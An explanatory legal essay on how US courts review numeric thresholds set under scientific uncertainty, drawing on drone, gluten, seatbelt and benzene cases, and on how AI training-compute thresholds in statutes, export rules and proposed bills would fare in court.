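# Judicial review of numeric thresholds set under scientific uncertainty, and how an AI threshold would fare

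## What a court reviews when an agency picks a number

A numeric threshold is a cutoff above or below which a legal duty applies. Agencies set them for the pollution a factory may emit, the chemicals a worker may breathe and the gluten a "gluten-free" biscuit may contain. Agencies use a number to turn a broad instruction from the legislature, such as "protect public health", into a rule that companies can check and inspectors can enforce. In both the United States and the European Union, a person or company hurt by the number can often ask a court to strike it down. In this process, called judicial review, judges ask whether the law allowed the agency to set the number and whether the agency reached it in a defensible way. They are not supposed to substitute the number they would have preferred. For US federal agencies, most of the ground rules come from the Administrative Procedure Act of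 1946, or APA.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has a measure (the quantity it counts), a value (the number itself) and a duty that the number triggers, and a challenger can contest any of the three. For example, under the Federal Aviation Administration's current instructions, *How to Register Your Drone*, a person who flies only for recreation need not register a drone under 250 grams. The measure is weight, the value is 250 grams and the duty is registration.

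In November 2015 the FAA brought together manufacturers, retailers, pilots' groups and police chiefs to advise it. According to the *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), they considered speed, kinetic energy, payload, cameras and the ability to fly out of the operator's sight as alternatives to weight. They chose weight largely because owners would understand it and so comply. Weight is a proxy for the chance that a falling drone kills someone, which is harder to observe.

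The value drew more complaints. Some members thought 250 grams was so low that it would cover toys and make the scheme look silly. Others wanted no exemption. Several pointed to countries that had adopted, or were considering, cutoffs of one or two kilograms.

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, then sued over the duty to register, not the 250-gram threshold. A 2012 statute barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". In *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the registration requirement was plainly such a rule. The court struck the requirement down for hobbyists without discussing whether 250 grams was sensible. Congress restored it that December, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Just in Time for the Holidays Drone Registration is Back* (2017), and the threshold stayed at 250 grams.

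### Why science rarely yields the value

The drone task force did have a calculation, and it is worth following because the science runs out at a visible point. The group began with a British defence study, which it took from a later report: an object carrying 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it strikes on the head. With assumed figures for the drone's size and air resistance, a 250-gram drone in free fall reaches about 25 metres per second and carries roughly that energy. The group then estimated the risk of a death per flight hour:

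(drone area × people per square metre × share of people outdoors × chance a strike kills) ÷ hours between failures

= (0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10^-8

The estimated risk is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. Every input is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to each. For example, if a drone failed every 1,000 hours instead of every 100, the estimated risk would be one-tenth as high. The estimate also assumes the population density of a dense city, although the agency already prohibited flights over unprotected people not involved in the operation.

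No experiment can settle whether 4.7 × 10^-8 is low enough. The task force compared it with an acceptable risk of about 10^-9 for commercial air transport and an actual risk of about 5 × 10^-5 for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The drone figure is nearly 50 times higher than the first and about 1,000 times lower than the second. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than private flying. Their question has some force, because even if a drone of the same size were certain to kill anyone it hit, the risk would still be around 300 times below the general aviation figure. The 250-gram threshold therefore depends heavily on which risk one is prepared to accept. The risk also rises smoothly with weight, so a drone of 251 grams is practically as dangerous as one of 249, yet only the heavier one is subject to the duty.

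Sometimes an agency's data fall well short of establishing a cutoff. This happened when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined "gluten-free" for people with celiac disease, whom gluten makes ill. Its scientists started with studies in which patients ate measured amounts of gluten, then applied "uncertainty factors", multipliers that allow for gaps in the data and differences between people. The FDA reported in the Federal Register (2013) that this gave levels of concern between 0.01 and 0.06 parts per million (ppm), but it adopted a limit of 20 ppm, hundreds of times higher.

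The FDA chose 20 ppm partly because it regarded its own safety estimate as possibly conservative and highly uncertain. No valid test could verify gluten levels below 1 ppm, and the 20 ppm figure came from what laboratories could reliably detect. The agency also expected manufacturers to drop the label if the limit were much lower, which would leave patients with fewer foods and might make them sicker. FDA Law Blog's *Whew! “Gluten-Free” Claim Threshold Remains 20 ppm* (2013) quoted the agency's explanation, which also listed ease of enforcement, economics and trade among the considerations. These are respectable arguments for 20 ppm, but only some of them concern gluten's effects on the body.

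### The test in *State Farm*

Judges who cannot determine the right number need another way to tell a reasonable choice from a bad one. Under Section 706 of the APA (official text at govinfo), they must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The standard account of those words comes from Justice Byron White's 1983 Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (*State Farm*), a case about seatbelts.

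In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. The department's highway safety agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars. But by 1981 the industry planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, mostly a kind that a driver could detach once and leave detached. The agency decided that it could no longer predict much benefit from the rule, which would cost about $1 billion. It rescinded the rule, and insurers sued.

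White called the court's review narrow: judges must not substitute their judgment for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He then listed four faults, any one of which would normally sink a rule. Applied to thresholds, they look like this:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. An opponent of the gluten limit could have asked whether Congress meant trade to count.
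- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The drone task force left out collisions with aircraft, which worried the pilots' groups, though it noted the omission and gave a reason (there were no data).
- It offered an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. The FDA would have been exposed had it called 20 ppm safe for every celiac patient. It made the claim only for the large majority.
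- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it. An agency whose calculation pointed to 250 grams and which then wrote 250 kilograms would qualify.

The seatbelt agency committed the second fault. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still believed were effective, but its statement did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed on this point.

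The justices split five to four on the belts, and this split matters more for anyone defending a number under uncertainty. The agency had found that it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use. The appeals court had put the rise needed to justify the cost at 13 points and faulted the agency for having no evidence that the rule would fall short. White rejected that demand for direct proof. He accepted that data often fail to settle a regulatory issue and that the agency must then use judgment, but he said it may not just recite "substantial uncertainty" and stop. In his view the agency had overlooked inertia, because an automatic belt keeps working by itself once reattached, so the many drivers who wore belts now and then might wear them much more. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the agency's explanation adequate,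 if "by no means a model". Both sides would let an agency act on incomplete evidence, but they disagreed about how much it must explain when it does.

### Hard-look review and the record

Lawyers call the demanding form of this test hard-look review. The court checks the agency's data, its reasoning, the alternatives it considered and its replies to public comments. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce 2026) describes how the appeals courts enforce it at each stage of making a rule. An agency must first publish a proposal that adequately foreshadows the final rule and discloses the data behind it. The agency then takes comments, and when it issues the final rule, it must answer every well-supported criticism.

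The gluten rule shows how this affects agency practice. The FDA proposed 20 ppm in 2007, before it had done its safety assessment. When the assessment produced figures low enough to call that limit into question, the agency published them, reopened the comment period in 2011 and asked whether it should change the limit in response. It answered the objections one by one in the final rule. A challenger could still think 20 ppm too high, but would have little basis for accusing the FDA of hiding the evidence against it.

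A US court normally reviews only the administrative record, which is the evidence and comments the agency had when it decided. The agency cannot justify a weak number with a study it commissions after it is sued, and a company that withheld its best evidence during the comment period usually cannot introduce it in court.

An agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. In *State Farm*, the carmakers' side argued that airbags might be hard to fit in small cars and might annoy the public. Those reasons may have been valid, but the agency had never given them, and Justice White refused to accept them from lawyers after the fact. A court will still uphold an explanation of "less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. Courts also give agencies extra room on scientific questions. The 2025 Harvard paper *When Is Expertise-Based Deference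 Warranted?* notes that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Baltimore Gas*, judges should be at their most deferential on these questions.

Pierce, who wants to keep hard-look review, concedes that it is difficult to square with the APA's text. When Congress passed the act, the Supreme Court's most recent decision on "arbitrary and capricious" was a 1935 case that required only a plausible theory from the agency's lawyer, without findings or evidence. If courts returned to that standard, almost any threshold would survive review. The justices have not returned to it so far, and in 2025 they unanimously relied on a requirement closely related to hard-look review, that an agency explain a change of position.

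Courts in the European Union review complex technical judgments for "manifest error of assessment", which means they ask whether the evidence makes the authority's assessment implausible.

### Thresholds for AI models

The usual measure for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a cutoff in that unit. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which trigger extra duties. California's figure, 10^26, appeared in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which he signed in 2025. A capability threshold sets the cutoff by what a model can do, usually measured by a test. An early version of SB 1047 had one alongside its compute threshold, covering models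 that could be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before training starts, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the value. Legislatures set both the EU and California numbers, so the APA does not apply to them, but it would apply if Congress left the choice to a federal agency.

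### The order of the questions

Before a court reviews the number, it decides whether this challenger may bring this claim at this time, and many cases end there. Taylor's second complaint, against flight restrictions around Washington, may have been as strong as his first, but he filed it more than two months after a 60-day deadline, so Kavanaugh did not rule on its merits.

The court next turns to the statute. Bolinder (2026) maintains that before applying *State Farm*, judges must find the grant of authority, decide how far it extends and check that the agency stayed inside it. They owe the agency no deference on what the statute means, since the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024. For a threshold, the court must ask whether Congress allowed this measure, this value and this duty.

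Arbitrary-and-capricious review begins only then. The judges consider whether the evidence supports the agency's view of the risk, and how far to trust its scientists on that question. They also check whether the agency explained why it chose this value over nearby ones, and whether the model or proxy behind it fits the facts. If the agency has changed an older number, it must explain the change. An agency that fails on any of these points can still argue over the remedy, because the court can either cancel the rule (vacatur) or send it back for better reasons while leaving it in force.

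## Getting a threshold before a US court

Since 2023, drafters have put the figure 10^26 FLOP into an executive order, an export-control rule, a California statute and several bills in Congress, including the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), each time with roughly the same models in mind. A developer challenging the figure in court would have very different chances depending on who had set it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats this as a trade-off for lawmakers: a number in a statute is harder to enact and update, but it is immune to some challenges that could defeat an agency's number.

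| Who sets 10^26 | Example | Available challenge | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature, by statute | California's SB 53 | Constitutional claim | Rational basis (stricter if the duty burdens speech) |
| An agency, by ordinary rule | An increase under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Suit under the APA | No deference on what the statute means, then arbitrary-and-capricious review |
| The Commerce Department, by export-control rule | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Constitutional claim, or claim that the department exceeded its powers | Ordinary constitutional tests, or breach of a clear statutory prohibition |
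| The president, by executive order | Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | Claim that the order lacks legal authority or violates the Constitution | No arbitrary-and-capricious review of the president's own choice |
| An agency, by guidance or a voluntary scheme | Hypothetical | Usually none, unless the scheme binds in practice | If it does bind, the same as for a rule |

### A number in a statute

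SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a developer with a model at 1.1 × 10^26 complains that a rival at 0.9 × 10^26 has a better model but none of these duties. It would have to argue that California had denied it equal protection of the laws. For ordinary economic regulation, courts apply rational-basis review to that argument, which is about the most lenient test in American law.

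The leading case is *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Congress had required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise, but exempted some that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that ran satellite dishes for apartment blocks objected that the same equipment needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Supreme Court, said the law stood if any conceivable facts would justify the distinction. The challenger must rule out every possible justification, and the legislature's actual motives are irrelevant. The legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". To justify the distinction, Thomas suggested that commonly owned systems might be too small to be worth regulating, and that an operator that linked separately owned buildings might gain a local monopoly.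 He added that judges should be especially restrained when a legislature has to draw a line somewhere.

Courts are just as lenient about proxies. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), a state police officer had passed a physical examination four months before the state retired him at 50, as its law required. The state could have tested older officers individually, and the Supreme Court recognized that age was an imperfect guide to fitness, but the Court still upheld the law. A developer whose enormous model turned out to be mediocre would be in much the same position, and California could reply that capability tends to rise with compute.

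Courts do not give agency rules the leniency they give statutes. In *State Farm*, the Department of Transportation argued that arbitrary-and-capricious review required only the minimal rationality that the Constitution requires of a statute. Justice White rejected the argument in a footnote. A court can therefore strike down a rule that rests on speculation that would be enough to uphold a statute.

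Plaintiffs occasionally win rational-basis cases. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with Louisiana monks who wanted to sell caskets, because it could find no rational purpose in a law that reserved the trade for funeral directors. A safety threshold would be hard to portray that way. A developer would probably do better to challenge SB 53's requirement that companies publish information, which it could call compelled speech under the First Amendment. If a court applied a stricter test for that reason, California would have to show how well the law fits its purpose, and the court might then scrutinize the threshold seriously.

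SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition, but only the legislature can adopt them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027, and opponents could have challenged that figure under California administrative law.

### Export controls

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of some models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 operations for unpublished weights. Courts can usually review a number chosen by an agency under the APA, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts the department's export-control functions from the APA's rulemaking procedures and its chapter on judicial review. The department therefore need not invite comments on the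 number, and a court cannot strike it down as arbitrary and capricious.

Despite the exemption, a developer could still bring constitutional claims, such as that the control restricts speech or that the government denied it due process. It could also claim that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but courts read this claim narrowly. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the department's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour, arguing that the export statute did not allow listings on human-rights grounds. The appeals court in Washington said that the company had to identify a clear and mandatory prohibition that the department had violated, and that it had not done so. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared *ultra vires* claims to a "Hail Mary pass". A developer might win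 if the export statute forbade controls on models below a stated size, but the statute contains no such figure, and evidence that 10^26 was a poor choice would not help.

In May 2025 Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. It also warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a company that had relied on the press release could not be certain it was safe from enforcement.

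Commerce can also control particular models without a general threshold. On June 12, 2026, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for specified items. The exemption from APA review covers these letters as well as rules.

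### Executive orders and voluntary schemes

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties for models trained on more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations* calls that figure a placeholder because the order told Commerce to write its own technical definition and update it. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so nobody could have used that statute to challenge Biden for failing to properly consider 10^25 or 10^27. A developer could have argued that no statute allowed him to demand the reports, the kind of argument that defeated President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, and a court could have reviewed a final version, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

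A company that ignores guidance or a voluntary scheme breaks no law, so courts usually cannot review these either. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, disclaims any mandatory licence for new models and led to a "voluntary framework" for their developers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It points out that two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly received approval for a broad launch in July.

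Courts sometimes review guidance that an agency treats as binding. A developer that could prove the government would punish it for refusing a request would have a reasonable argument for review. But if the punishment came through export controls, the APA would not apply, and a company that had already agreed to the request would be an awkward plaintiff.

### When a rule is ready for court

Suppose instead that Congress tells Commerce to set a threshold by ordinary rule, and the department chooses 10^26. The APA allows suits only over "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A published final rule normally qualifies, but a proposed threshold does not, even if developers have already changed their plans because of it.

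The dispute must also be ripe, meaning that a court can sensibly decide it before the agency has applied the rule to anyone. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug companies challenged a rule that made them print a drug's generic name wherever its brand name appeared on a label. The Supreme Court let them sue immediately because the issue was purely legal and they would otherwise have had to choose between reprinting their labels and risking prosecution. A developer about to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP faces the same sort of choice, unlike a start-up that has never used more than 10^24 FLOP and has no definite plan to do so.

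Some statutes set short deadlines, such as the 60 days that Taylor missed with his second drone complaint. Otherwise a challenger generally has six years. Most appeals courts used to count the six years from the day the agency issued the rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six to three that the six years begin when the rule first injures the plaintiff. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, had joined a lawsuit in 2021 against the Federal Reserve's 2011 cap on the fee for most debit-card payments, which was 21 cents plus 0.05% of the transaction. A district judge then ruled the cap unlawful in August 2025 but suspended the ruling during an appeal.

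This matters more for a compute threshold than for most other numeric thresholds. If training runs keep growing, new companies will cross a fixed threshold every year, and each will have six years from its own injury to sue. The agency could never treat the number as settled, although a later challenger would ordinarily have to rely on the evidence the agency had when it issued the rule. A company that sues directly in the EU's courts has only about two months.

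### Who may sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A developer above the threshold can easily show this, because the rule costs it money and striking down the rule would end that expense.

Companies that a rule does not regulate can also have standing to challenge it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles but placed no duty on the fuel producers themselves. The government's side argued that carmakers might keep building electric cars anyway, so a win for the fuel producers would not increase petrol sales. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of seven, reasoned from ordinary economics that rules designed to reduce the use of a fuel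 hurt those who sell it, and that removing the rules would probably help them. By the same reasoning, a chip supplier might be able to challenge a compute threshold that led its customers to train smaller models, if it could show the lost sales.

A public-interest group that thinks a 10^26 threshold is too lax has a much harder task, because it must show that a model below the threshold would injure its members and that a stricter threshold would probably prevent the injury. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable complaint in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decision to relax its conditions on an abortion pill. The doctors did not prescribe the pill, and the Court found their predictions that they would be harmed too speculative. The Court added that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose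 a policy.

Groups have sometimes won the right to sue by calculating the risk to their members. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The evidence suggested that the exemptions gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so a few of them would probably fall ill, and the appeals court in Washington ruled that this was enough for the group to sue.

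The same arithmetic is less helpful for AI. Imagine that a lax threshold adds a 1% chance each year of an incident that kills 50 Americans at random, which is close to the scale at which the FRONTIER Act would classify a risk as catastrophic. With 340 million people in the country, one person's added risk is

(0.01 × 50) ÷ 340,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-9 per year

Over 70 years that comes to about 1 in 10 million, roughly a fiftieth of the risk in the pesticide case. In a group with half a million members, the expected number of deaths would be 0.05. That number would be far larger for a far deadlier incident, but a court would still ask where the 1% came from, and no group could answer as confidently as the experts on skin cancer.

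Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in *Diamond*, warned that the decision would strengthen the impression that moneyed interests get into court more easily than ordinary citizens. Her concern seems justified for AI thresholds, because companies that want a threshold loosened can point to their compliance costs, while people who want it tightened have to predict a disaster.

The group may have a better claim if the threshold triggers a duty to publish. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending. The law required this of political committees, defined partly as groups that raised or spent more than $1,000 a year. The Supreme Court held that being denied information the law requires someone to publish can be an injury. If Commerce unlawfully raised a compute threshold and some safety reports were no longer published as a result, a group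 that used those reports could make a similar claim.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office described it as part of the Great American AI Act, which the pair had released as a discussion draft in June. The bill would write 10^26 operations into federal law as the definition of a frontier model. Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would have heavier duties. The top tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

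A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these numbers, but not lower them, through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. A new number would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

A challenge to the original 10^26 would therefore get rational-basis review, while a later increase could be challenged under the APA. No lawsuit could make the Under Secretary go below 10^26, because the bill gives no power to do so. This fits badly with the bill's own criteria, under which the official must choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms allow a smaller training run to produce an equally dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the number.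 The provision for raising the compute figure also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions have numbers instead of letters. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but the error would be easy to fix.

The bill sets no special procedure for suits over threshold increases, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions judicial review only for emergency orders. The APA's usual rules, including the six-year limit on filing suit, would presumably apply to the thresholds.

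Emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model, or use of it, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional claims. The developer could demand a hearing at the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the Secretary then issued a final order, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Only a "frontier developer" could receive such an order, so the compute threshold would also determine which companies the government could stop.

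The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official tried another route. That might allow courts to hear a dispute like the one over Anthropic's models, if the government had acted on that ground. The bill would also block states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of its targets.

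The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also uses 10^26. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The revised number would be legislation, so a challenger would again have to overcome rational-basis review. Another proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

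None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. In early September, LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

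## Whether the statute permits the measure and the number

In 2010 the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," which it defined as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the range because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses the case to show how judicial review has changed since then. Today, judges would adopt the better of the two readings unless they found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

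### How much of the choice Congress left to the agency

The change came with *Loper Bright*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) relied on the APA's instruction that courts "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires judges to defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices, but not to its reading of statutes. An agency defending a threshold therefore gets less deference at this step than at any other.

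However, the Court added that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that the agency has discretion. Congress may tell an agency to define a term. In one of the Court's examples, which is close to a threshold, companies must report a defect in a nuclear facility that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. Congress may also use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In either case, judges decide how far the discretion extends, then apply *State Farm* to how the agency used it.

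Suppose a statute regulates "large" factories and an agency sets the cutoff at 500 workers. If the statute refers to factories that are "large, as defined by the Secretary", a court will ask only whether 500 is an acceptable definition of large and whether the agency explained it. If the statute just says "large", the court may decide the meaning for itself. That is hard to do, because the word clearly excludes a workshop of six people but gives a judge no basis for choosing 500 over 450. Some judges will probably conclude that Congress must have meant the agency to choose. Even so, when the agency's authority is only implied, *Legal Considerations* expects challenges to succeed more often than they used to.

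Its AI example is based on the capability threshold in the early draft of SB 1047, which was tied to the performance of 2024 models. An agency might want to publish the equivalent amount of compute each year, as training methods improve. If the statute did not expressly allow this, a developer could argue that the agency had no power to set the figure. Even an express power to update the compute figure might not let the agency switch to another measure if compute stopped being useful.

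### The benzene case

An agency with clear authority to choose a number may still have to establish certain facts before setting it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, faced this requirement when it tried to lower the limit for benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents.

In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing consensus standard for benzene of 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. Later studies showed that workers who breathed much higher concentrations were more likely to get leukemia. In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit to 1 ppm. It estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million and spend up to $205 million more in the first year. Judging by its figures, about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

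Benzene causes cancer, and nobody had proved that any level was safe, so OSHA assumed, under its general policy on carcinogens, that every exposure carried some risk. The statute required it to set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers a material impairment of health. OSHA took this to mean that the limit had to be as low as industry could manage, which it judged to be 1 ppm. When it published its proposal, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on how dangerous 10 ppm was, because that did not matter under its reading of the statute.

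The evidence about 10 ppm was thin. A Dow Chemical study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate and said it was impossible to quantify the benefits precisely.

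The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. He started from a definition that OSHA had not cited in its explanation, under which a standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that "safe" cannot mean free of all risk, because people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. Before OSHA could change the limit, it had to find that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm and that a lower limit would reduce it. OSHA also had the burden of showing that a significant risk was more likely than not. Stevens pointed out that Congress sometimes puts this burden on industry, as it did for pesticides, but had not done so here.

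Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by significant. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and Stevens did not say where between them the line falls. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, but agencies and courts have cited the examples ever since.

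The industry witness's own estimate comes out surprisingly close to the higher figure. It assumed about 30,000 workers, so the risk to each would be at most

2 ÷ 6 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5 per year

Over a 45-year career, this risk is about 1 in 2,000. Perhaps OSHA could have accepted the estimate, called that risk significant and kept its 1 ppm limit. Stevens considered that the agency might have thought two lives every six years were worth saving, but OSHA had never said so, and he would not make the finding for it.

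Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that an agency without good data would have to wait for workers to die or else mislead the public with a meaningless finding. Stevens replied that OSHA had not really tried to estimate the risk, because it believed that only absolute safety would do. He also made several allowances for uncertainty:

- OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or prove its case with anything like scientific certainty.
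- It could make cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, so long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.
- It could require monitoring and medical tests below the limit, then use the results to decide whether to lower it further.

Stevens agreed with Marshall in a footnote that whether a risk is tolerable is largely a policy question. OSHA therefore needed evidence for the size of the risk, but had much more freedom to decide whether a risk of that size was significant.

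This makes the requirement less severe than it first appears. OSHA eventually produced a proper risk assessment and adopted 1 ppm again in 1987. The benzene case had left open whether OSHA must also show that the benefits of a limit justify its costs. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that it need not, because Congress had told the agency to protect workers as far as feasible. Both rulings depend on the wording of OSHA's statute, so an agency with a different statute may have to make a different finding, or none.

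### Limits for 428 substances

By 1988 OSHA had completed rules for only 24 individual substances, and it calculated that at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use. So in 1989 it issued a single rule covering 428 substances, which lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for another 164 that had none. Industry groups sued because they thought many of the limits were too strict, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued because it thought the limits were too lax. Both accused OSHA of skipping work that the statute required.

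In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), Judge Peter Fay of the federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted that OSHA could put many substances in one rule, but held that each limit "must be able to stand independently". OSHA had estimated that the whole rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. It had rarely estimated the risk from any particular substance, so the court could not tell which limits would help anyone.

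Some of the limits seemed to have very weak support. The one for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, seemed to rest on a single study in which animals had shown almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. The union also had good examples. OSHA estimated that the new limit for vinyl bromide would still allow 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. It said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis, but did not claim that a lower limit was infeasible.

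OSHA replied that it had built safety factors, like the FDA's uncertainty factors for gluten, into many of the limits. Fay found this too close to the reasoning that had failed in the benzene case. He added that even if the statute allowed safety factors, OSHA had not explained how it chose the factor for each substance.

OSHA's statute requires "substantial evidence" for each standard, a test the court regarded as more demanding than the APA's usual one. An agency reviewed under the usual test might therefore get slightly more latitude. But if its statute requires a finding about each substance, it still cannot make one finding for all of them.

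The court cancelled the whole rule, without deciding how many of the limits OSHA could have defended separately. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that removed the new limits, OSHA said that many of the old limits it now had to enforce dated from before 1968 and did not protect workers well enough. The 164 newly regulated substances went back to having no federal limit of their own. Most of the old limits were still in force three decades later. If OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year was even roughly right, the agency's shortcut seriously harmed workers.

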